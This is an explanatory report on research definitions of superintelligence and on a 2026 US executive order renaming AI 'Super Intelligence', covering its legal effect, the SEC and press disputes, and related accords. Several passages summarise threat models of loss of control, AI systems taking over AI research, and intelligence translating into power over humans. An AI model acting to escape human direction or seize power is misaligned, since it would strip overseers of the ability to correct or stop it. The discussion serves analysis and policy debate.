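# "Superintelligence" as a policy term and the rejection of global control of AI

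## What do researchers mean by superintelligence?

In AI research, superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, a nearly identical name for something far broader. The order, which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes, cites the "transformative capabilities of these technologies" as the reason for the change. That same month, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Much of the case for international control rests on fears about superintelligence in the researchers' sense, which nobody has shown to exist yet, while the order covers software that millions of people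 already use.

### Terms the dispute takes for granted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program. Most of the current debate is about general-purpose models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text, images and code. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models.

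Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. However, it is not a stable measure of capability. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Algorithms have meanwhile become more efficient, so the same number of operations yields more capability each year. The researchers multiply the annual gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

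Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine of them. Mark Gubrud, in a 1997 article about military technology, defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term from 2001, defined it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, without specifying the tasks or the people. OpenAI's charter sets the standard at "most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots already qualified because they could handle almost any topic. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough when the answers are unreliable. The same disagreements recur in definitions of superintelligence.

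Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. People may hand decisions to machines until they can no longer take those decisions back, someone may release an autonomous agent, or AI systems may take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can supervise. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

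### Good's machine and Bostrom's definitions

The research concept of superintelligence is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than humans are. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

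Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, so worries about loss of control are as old as the concept. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted Good's condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

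It follows from Good's definition that a machine better at everything is also better at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues compare these two rates. If each new capability requires exponentially more effective compute than the last, progress is slow even while compute grows exponentially. If gains in capability raise the growth rate itself, growth becomes hyperbolic and in theory reaches infinity at a finite date. Real systems usually run into limits long before that, and growth levels off in an S-curve. Nobody knows where it would level off for AI research, since AI has only just begun to automate it. Many researchers accept Good's definition but doubt that an explosion would follow.

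The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it would be made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although both can do things no individual can, he argued that neither is an intellect and that in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

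Sixteen years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom settled on a version that most later writers repeat or adapt, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The book also distinguishes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
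- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and one can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, however long they take. The usual comparison is between humans and other animals.

Each form is suited to different work, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results in the long run. The collective form is slightly at odds with the 1998 paper, in which Bostrom did not count existing organisations as superintelligent. In 2014 he allowed that a group might qualify if it were good enough across enough fields. Whether a group can qualify is now a practical question, because a company can run millions of copies of the same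 model at once.

It is hard to say how much extra intelligence a million copies would bring. A commenter under the reading-group guide claims to have found that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. Nobody in the exchange has published the data, so the exchange is weak evidence for either explanation. But it does show why one cannot assume that many capable minds would amount to a vastly more capable one.

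### A grid in place of a single line

Bostrom's definition describes an endpoint. Morris and colleagues wanted to describe the stages before it, and their grid has become a common reference for separating how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do, which the word "superhuman" conflates.

The rows of the grid measure performance. "Emerging" systems equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" systems the 90th, and "Exceptional" systems the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform every human. The two columns measure generality, separating narrow systems, which do a clearly bounded task, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may score higher on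 some.

The bottom row of the grid lists two systems under "Superhuman Narrow AI": AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's leading scientists can, and the chess program Stockfish. The general cell beside them is labeled "Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)" and marked "not yet achieved". A program can therefore be superhuman at chess without being close to superintelligence. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a second scale that runs from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous agent, and they stress that people may choose to use a very capable system as a tool.

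The grid's makers acknowledge that it is incomplete. They propose no set of tests for the general column and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google paper that proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities for measuring such progress, still reports a lack of empirical grounding. It says this lack makes effective governance harder to design.

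### Where the definitions disagree

Put side by side, the definitions share a direction and little else.

| Source | Better than whom | By how much | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much | Practically every field, social skills included |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
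| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Every human | Any margin | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Humans | Vastly | Nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large, well-organised groups of experts | Reliably, and perhaps ten times faster | Virtually all tasks of human interest |

The first column matters most. Good and the early Bostrom had one brilliant person in mind. Genewein and colleagues compare their system with the best that a large, coordinated group could achieve if it recruited from the whole of humanity. This is about as close as any of these texts comes to "all of us together". As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. That is at least 100,000 person-years of work. The system has to beat them reliably and should need perhaps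 a tenth of the time.

The definition limits humans to the tools of 2010 because human performance rises as tools improve. Without a cutoff, a group of people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues considered another standard, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected it, partly because the threshold might rise as tools improve, and partly because it could lead people to conclude that humans would be obsolete, even though someone would still have to decide what the system is for.

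A system could pass Good's test and fail this one by a wide margin. A program somewhat cleverer than the best physicist at physics, the best novelist at novels and so on would surpass every individual, but a whole research field might still outdo it. That gap might not last, because the program's owner could run many copies, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly count a collective of millions of instances as one system. Whether the copies would close the gap depends on how much extra minds add, which remains unsettled.

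The texts are mostly vague about how far a superintelligence must outperform humans. Hendrycks and colleagues write "vastly better than humans" in their abstract, but on the next page they describe systems "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", which a system could do by a tiny margin. Morris and colleagues set no minimum margin. Yudkowsky is more careful in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry. His definition requires a system, in every cognitive domain, either to outperform all humans by a significant margin or to perform as well as possible. The second alternative covers games like noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could not beat a competent child because perfect play ends in a draw.

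As for tasks, Good and Yudkowsky write "all", which taken literally lets a single exception disqualify a system. Most of the others soften this with a word such as "virtually" or "nearly", and none of them says how many exceptions it tolerates. Morris and colleagues leave out physical work, so a system that could not fold laundry would still qualify. There is one rigorous way to say "all tasks", and Genewein and colleagues use it as a backdrop. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

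$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where μ runs over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect to earn at that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so that simple tasks weigh more. Under this measure intelligence is a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence as regions on it and a theoretical agent named AIXI at the top. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. What the formula supplies is an argument that "more generally intelligent" can have a precise meaning. It does not tell an inspector, or a court, which side of a line a given model falls on.

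### What companies mean by the word

Companies have added adjectives to the term. In a July 2025 letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised everyone an assistant that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, described "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced systems that serve people, stay within limits and tend to focus on particular domains, with medicine as a leading example.

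"Personal" describes who gets the system and "humanist" describes whom it serves, so neither specifies a level of performance. Both men were also setting their firms apart from rivals. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, a medical system better than every doctor would be superhuman and narrow, in the same cell as AlphaFold. Suleyman had earlier preferred a more modest term, "Artificial Capable Intelligence", which Morris and colleagues discuss. He proposed testing for it by whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within a few months. Wang signed a strategy paper that compares superintelligence with the nuclear bomb, and a few months later went to lead the Meta division with "superintelligence" in its name.

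Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, have the most demanding definition in the table, so there is no single industry usage that the US order could have copied. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk adopted the new government term in Trump's presence, but that is little evidence of which terms his engineers use.

### The systems of late 2026

AI results from the past year would have startled most of the people who wrote these definitions. Genewein and colleagues list some of them, several from OpenAI. AI systems have helped prove that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that proof-checking software can verify. One project translated the 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a programming tool, into another programming language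 in under two weeks. Another found and validated nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

The code migration shows speed, at least 35,000 lines a day. But it is weak evidence by Genewein and colleagues' own standard, because tens of thousands of programmers given ten years would certainly have managed the job. The mathematics is better evidence. A system that settles a problem specialists have failed to settle after years of trying has gone beyond what the field has achieved, though perhaps not beyond what it could achieve with an all-out effort. However, the same list includes "candidate refutations" of a well-known conjecture in computer science, which are not yet established results.

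A list of triumphs also does not show how often the same systems fail, or at what, and the definitions depend on those failures. Under the approach of Morris and colleagues, one rules a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately, however well it does on other tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who knew of the 2026 results, write that current models are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". They are referring to AGI, which they set at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. If the models are too narrow to meet that standard, they fall well short of superintelligence under every definition in the table.

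Cost is a lesser obstacle. Some of these feats needed very expensive runs, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute for a fixed piece of AI work gets at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Morris and colleagues also assign a system's level by what it has been shown to do, whether or not anyone can afford to deploy it.

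Tom's Hardware says the latest models are "nowhere near" superintelligence as experts describe it. There is good evidence that they haven't reached it, but nobody has a way to measure how far away they are, and such uneven progress makes a measure hard to construct. A system could surpass every human at research mathematics and still fail at some ordinary office task, and developing the missing abilities might take fifteen years or one. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things when it arrives, so human-level AI and superintelligence may be less separate milestones than the terms suggest.

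### Does more intelligence mean more power?

Some critics think the concept is a mistake, however it is defined. The best-known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. They object to both utopian and dystopian writers for treating AI as something like a separate species. One of their diagrams contrasts two causal chains from growing capability to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, dkalish considers this contrast central to the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence assume that greater capability more or less automatically gives a model greater power, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept.

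A system's capability, meaning what it can do when given a task, is different from its power, meaning what it can bring about in the world. Power depends on what the system has access to, such as accounts, money, machinery, legal authority and people who do as it asks. A brilliant strategist in a locked room has great capability but very little power. If that is right, safety depends mostly on the institutions, incentives and rules that decide what AI may access, and less on the model's score.

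Plenty of writing about superintelligence does equate intelligence with power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI or superintelligence at all, says that the idea "intelligence = power" drives the present race, and argues that no human institution could reliably control the result. But the definitions in the table all describe performance, and none mentions power. Genewein and colleagues add that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since it would still be bound by the limits of physics and computation. The objection therefore applies mainly to what people infer from the concept, rather than to the concept itself.

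The usual defence of the inference compares humans with chimpanzees. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an argument some people make, that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands mainly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith acknowledges that human dominance may owe more to culture, technology and economic exchange than to individual brains, which have changed little while human power has grown enormously. He replies that AI systems can also form groups and build technology, and that using technology better than humans do is a large part of what would make them formidable.

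Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case if superintelligence means a machine that merely outthinks any individual, because individuals have never run the world by cleverness alone. Their answer is weaker if it means a system that outperforms organised groups of tens of thousands of experts. The cultural explanation attributes human power to companies, armies and research fields, and such a system would do their cognitive work better than they do. It would still need access, but people ordinarily get access by negotiating and persuading, which are also cognitive tasks. Bostrom's 1998 list included them under "social skills". The disagreement is then about whether institutions could withhold access from such a system, and would keep doing so while their competitors did not.

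*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes a different part of the essay. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to the analogy with electricity, though it does not affect the distinction between capability and power.

The danger can also be described almost without the word superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between the consequential capabilities of AI systems at a given time and the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The quantities are schematic, and neither has an established unit. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, but the formula shows that control can fail because the ability to control AI is weak as well as because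 AI is highly capable. Systems well below human level in many fields can pose hard control problems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, a point Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. The absence of superintelligence in late 2026 therefore does not prove that the systems already in use are under adequate control.

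## What does the US order renaming AI change in law?

The order has changed the words federal agencies use, but so far it has not changed any statute. Trump signed it, as Executive Order 14434, on 29 September 2026. An executive order is the president's instruction to the departments and agencies under him, so he can use one to choose the words in their documents, but only Congress can rewrite a statute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that the order places no obligations on private parties and sets no penalty, so most companies can carry on as before. The firm singles out one provision that could matter later, an instruction to draft a new legal definition.

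### The text of the order

The order, formally titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), has four sections, which Hindustan Times printed in full. Trump gives his reasons in section 1, where he correctly credits American scientists with naming the field. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College, as IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* recounts. Trump then argues that frontier systems have outgrown the name because they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that the order was also meant to improve the technology's poor public image, a motive that does not appear in the text.

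This argument is about the most capable systems, but the order applies the new name to everything that federal law calls AI, including software such as a bank's fraud filter.

Under the last sentence of section 1, the executive branch is to use the new terms and "will not acknowledge" the old ones "in any applicable setting". Trump does not explain what counts as an applicable setting, and section 2, which contains the working instructions, does not repeat the phrase. Taken literally, the sentence could mean that an agency ignores a letter or a contract bid because the sender wrote "AI". No agency is known to have done this, but the law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals, filings and replies to agencies. The firm suggests that companies citing an existing statute, contract or grant may still want to use the term in that document.

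Section 2 directs agencies to use the new name and its abbreviation, as far as the law permits, on their websites and in letters, reports, policy papers, public statements and any other "non-statutory" documents. The order therefore leaves names written into statutes unchanged. Congress, for instance, set up a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and wrote its name into the US Code, so no agency can change that name by following the order.

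A second paragraph exempts existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants and other historical documents. This implies that new regulations may use the new term. That could cause problems when a regulation carries out a statute about "artificial intelligence", because the drafters would have to state that the two terms mean the same thing or risk legal disputes over whether they do.

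In section 3 of the order, Trump defines SI by pointing to an existing provision, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. The provision comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to formulate options.

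Section 9401(3) sets no level of performance and, unlike every research definition of superintelligence, does not compare the machine with people in any way. A program that predicts tomorrow's demand for umbrellas is SI under the order even if it is wrong half the time.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) had already used the same provision to define "artificial intelligence". The two names therefore cover the same systems, and swapping one for the other in an agency's report does not change what the report covers.

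Section 4 consists mostly of standard clauses. Agencies keep their existing legal powers and must stay within their budgets. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a citizen who finds "AI" on a federal website cannot use the order to sue for a correction.

### How agencies have complied

Most agencies seem to have adopted the term, though they sometimes fail to use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, was among the first. Wiley reports that within days of the order it posted a notice that it was updating its communications. IBTimes UK reports that the Food and Drug Administration later began using the new terms in applicable public communications, on 16 November, and that the Commerce Department used them in a 27 November notice about an export programme.

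72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian news item relaying reporting by The Atlantic, says that the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security have rewritten their websites, though traces of the old name remain. The Pentagon has put "super intelligence" in the name of its digital and AI office. In October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged a journalist to use the term, and Trump himself said "AI" in an interview.

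The Food and Drug Administration's announcement is the most informative of these, because the agency said the order puts no new obligations on people who submit information to it. A company seeking approval for a diagnostic program can still call it AI. The agency's reading is much milder than "will not acknowledge" would allow, and it fits the rest of the order better.

The renaming may still cause confusion. Wiley warns that federal vocabulary could diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. A hospital might have to follow a state law on "artificial intelligence" and a federal guide to "Super Intelligence", and its lawyers would have to check whether the two cover the same software. The hospital would have to pay for that work, but its duties would stay the same.

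### The proposal for a new definition

Trump chose the name before he asked for a separate definition of it. On 19 September he asked his social media followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. Three days later, at the UN, he announced a name that was not on the list. The order then gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of SI that reflects the capabilities in section 1.

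Kratsios had to assess whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing one. He also had to propose matching changes to statutes that mention artificial intelligence and recommend any further presidential or executive action needed to put the definition into use.

The deadline was 28 November 2026. As of early December, there was no public sign that Kratsios had delivered the proposal or that the White House had published it. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline because, as Arnold & Porter point out, the order does not say whether the proposal will be public. Wiley expected him to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international structures. Those policy aims are compatible with almost any definition.

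The definition chosen would matter if Congress adopted it. Wiley lists several laws that a change could affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, NIST's mandate to work on AI standards, and the authorizations for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

A bank might use a program that learned from past loans to predict which applicants will default. Humans set the objective, the program builds a model from data, and its predictions influence who gets a loan. The program clearly meets the current definition, so NIST can use its AI mandate to publish voluntary guidance on testing such programs for errors.

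If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the law and limited the new term to frontier systems, in the spirit of section 1, the term would no longer cover the bank's program. NIST might continue the work under its more general powers over measurement and standards, but it might not be able to use money that Congress had set aside for the AI mandate. If Congress instead adopted the researchers' meaning, no existing system would qualify, and NIST's mandate would be to set standards for something that nobody has built.

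A broader definition would cause the opposite problem. If Congress dropped the requirement that a system build a model by automated analysis, the mandate would cover a payroll program that calculates overtime by fixed rules. NIST's AI staff would then be responsible for a large share of ordinary business software.

The table sets out these hypothetical definitions, none of which Kratsios is known to have proposed.

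| System | Current definition | Frontier systems only | Researchers' superintelligence | No model-building required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program with fixed rules | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Program that predicts loan defaults | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Frontier model | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

Congress could also broaden the definition by removing the words about objectives set by humans. Those words might allow a developer to argue that the law does not cover an autonomous agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The argument is probably weak, because somebody normally starts such an agent with a task in mind, but it concerns the systems that people who fear loss of control worry about most.

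A narrower definition would also create a problem for the order. Agencies must write SI in place of AI, and any definition Congress enacts would override the order's. If Congress limited SI to frontier systems, the bank's program would no longer be SI, but agencies would still have instructions not to acknowledge the term "AI". The government would then have no approved name for most of the software it now calls artificial intelligence. Congress could avoid this most simply by changing the name and keeping the old definition, which would leave the coverage of all these laws unchanged.

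### The claim that the SEC will make the term mandatory

On the day the proposal was due, Trump complained on Truth Social after Fox News host Shannon Bream repeatedly said "artificial intelligence" on air. He wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", meaning the new name. This would take the name well beyond the government, because the SEC regulates US financial markets and decides much of what listed companies must tell investors. Trump did not say whom the requirement would cover or when it would begin, and the commission did not comment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term*.

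The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several options open to the SEC. One of the SEC's statutes allows it to define terms, so it could define "Super Intelligence" and then warn companies that a similar term would mislead investors. That claim seems hard to defend, because investors have been reading "artificial intelligence" in company reports for years, and "Super Intelligence" is more likely to give them a false idea of a product.

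The commission's staff could also issue guidance, look for the old term in company filings, and make companies that use it explain why. Guidance doesn't bind anyone the way a rule does, but many companies would probably change a word to avoid an argument with the people who review their filings. This approach might therefore achieve a good deal without a judge ever reviewing it.

To create a binding requirement, the SEC would probably have to go through formal rulemaking, including an analysis of costs and benefits for the companies that have to switch. Lawyers would have to revise thousands of documents, at a clear cost to those companies. A benefit is much harder to identify because the order gives both terms the same definition, so investors would learn nothing more from the new one.

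A rule would also invite a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. 72news.ru reports that an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC cannot force companies to use particular wording. The case is probably *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, which concerned a rule on minerals whose sale finances armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The rule made some companies state publicly that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The court objected to this compelled label but left most of the reporting duties in place, so the SEC can still tell companies what to disclose, and the ruling is narrower than the news item suggests.

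A rule on "Super Intelligence" looks more like the label than like an ordinary disclosure. Courts are more willing to uphold a requirement to state undisputed facts, and many people dispute that a loan-scoring program is superintelligent. The commission's best reply would be that the term is defined to mean the same as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3), so a company that uses it asserts nothing new. That might help with the constitutional objection, but the commission would also be conceding that the rule would tell investors nothing, which is the weakness in the cost-benefit analysis.

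William Birdthistle, a former director of the SEC's investment management division, doubts that the agency could enforce the change even with all its tools, 72news.ru reports. The SEC could regulate the annual report of Fox's parent company, which is publicly traded, but a rule about company filings would not cover what Fox anchors say on air. Bream, the anchor who prompted Trump's post, was still saying "AI" the next day.

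Atkins used the term in closing remarks at an SEC roundtable on 9 November, and *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that he called the rise of SI an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient. By 29 November the commission had announced no formal change. On 3 December its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the responsible use of Super Intelligence in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026). A staff member's statement is not a rule, and the subtitle suggests continuity. The SEC is using the term, as the order already required of agencies, but nothing it has said here obliges companies to use it.

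### The Gulf of America and the press

The nearest legal precedent is Trump's January 2025 order that federal agencies call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Yeni Şafak reports that in August 2026 he issued a similar order for Lake Ontario, which federal officials must now call Lake America. Like the SI order, these orders bound only the government.

The Associated Press, a news agency, kept using "Gulf of Mexico". In February 2025 the White House began barring its journalists from the Oval Office and the president's plane, and the agency sued. That April a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled for the agency, holding that once the White House opens such spaces to some journalists, it cannot exclude others because of their viewpoint. In June 2025 a divided panel of appeals judges suspended most of his order while the appeal went ahead, reasoning that the president may choose whom to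 admit to small, restricted spaces. This provisional decision let the White House penalize a news organization for its choice of a word.

A more recent ruling went further in the journalists' favour. In September 2026 the White House barred more than 70 journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico, and the three outlets sued. On 13 October Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, blocked the ban until the case is decided. He found that it probably violated the outlets' rights to free speech and due process, and WSVN's *Judge extends order blocking Trump from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico* quotes him calling it "unlawful viewpoint discrimination". The case concerns the press passes that reporters use to enter the White House, not the use of a name. Kelly left open whether Trump can exclude the outlets from the small pool that follows him into tight spaces, the kind of access the Associated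 Press had trouble securing. The Justice Department told the court the next day that it would appeal, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026).

Kelly's reasoning would matter a great deal if the White House punished a reporter for saying "AI". He rejected the government's claim that it was protecting national security, largely by quoting Trump's own posts and public statements about the outlets. Trump has already made a similar statement about the new name. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. He named no penalty, and there is no known case of a reporter losing a pass over the term. If one did, the post would be important evidence in the reporter's favour. A reporter whom the White House dropped from the pool would have a weaker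 case.

An SEC mandate would interfere with speech more directly than either of these bans. The Associated Press lost access, but no law required it to print "Gulf of America". Under a mandate, a listed company would have to use the government's word or break the law. The press cases help a company argue that officials may not punish people for their vocabulary, but the 2015 ruling on compelled labels is closer to its situation.

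### The measures that carry the name

The Trump administration also took steps in 2026 that address what AI systems do. The renaming would matter more than it has so far if the scope or legal force of those steps depended on the new name.

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a set of voluntary commitments, and Arnold & Porter describe its four layers of control:

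- Each company monitors what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. This covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes making sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls and the monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
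- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on what they find.

The accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", including those that did not sign. Replacing the name in its title with "artificial intelligence" would not change that scope or what each company promised. Its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", uses neither name. The order does not mention the accord.

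The accord may still acquire legal force in ordinary ways. A company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices. The SEC could act against a listed company if the gap between its promise and its conduct amounts to a material misrepresentation to investors. Arnold & Porter also expect some effects on companies that never signed. Customers may write the four layers into contracts, insurers may ask about them, and courts may come to treat them as what a reasonably careful developer does. The SEC therefore has a stronger legal basis for asking whether a company has the auditor it promised than for asking what it calls its models.

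On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also be members. *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (Combs, 2026) notes that Clayton once chaired the SEC. A new body like this gets its authority from the offices its members hold and from the president's instructions. Bessent, for example, had duties concerning frontier models before the force existed.

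He had them under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, almost four months before the renaming. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and never defines it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Much of the order is about defending government computer systems. It gave Bessent 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their patching. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

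The order's most important term is "covered frontier model". Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore covered. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

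Whether a model is covered therefore depends on how well it can hack. A system that was excellent at breaking into networks but poor at everything else could qualify despite being far from superintelligence, while one that outperformed every biologist might not if it was bad at cyber operations. The name does not affect either result, and Executive Order 14434 does not require anyone to update the wording, because it exempts earlier presidential actions.

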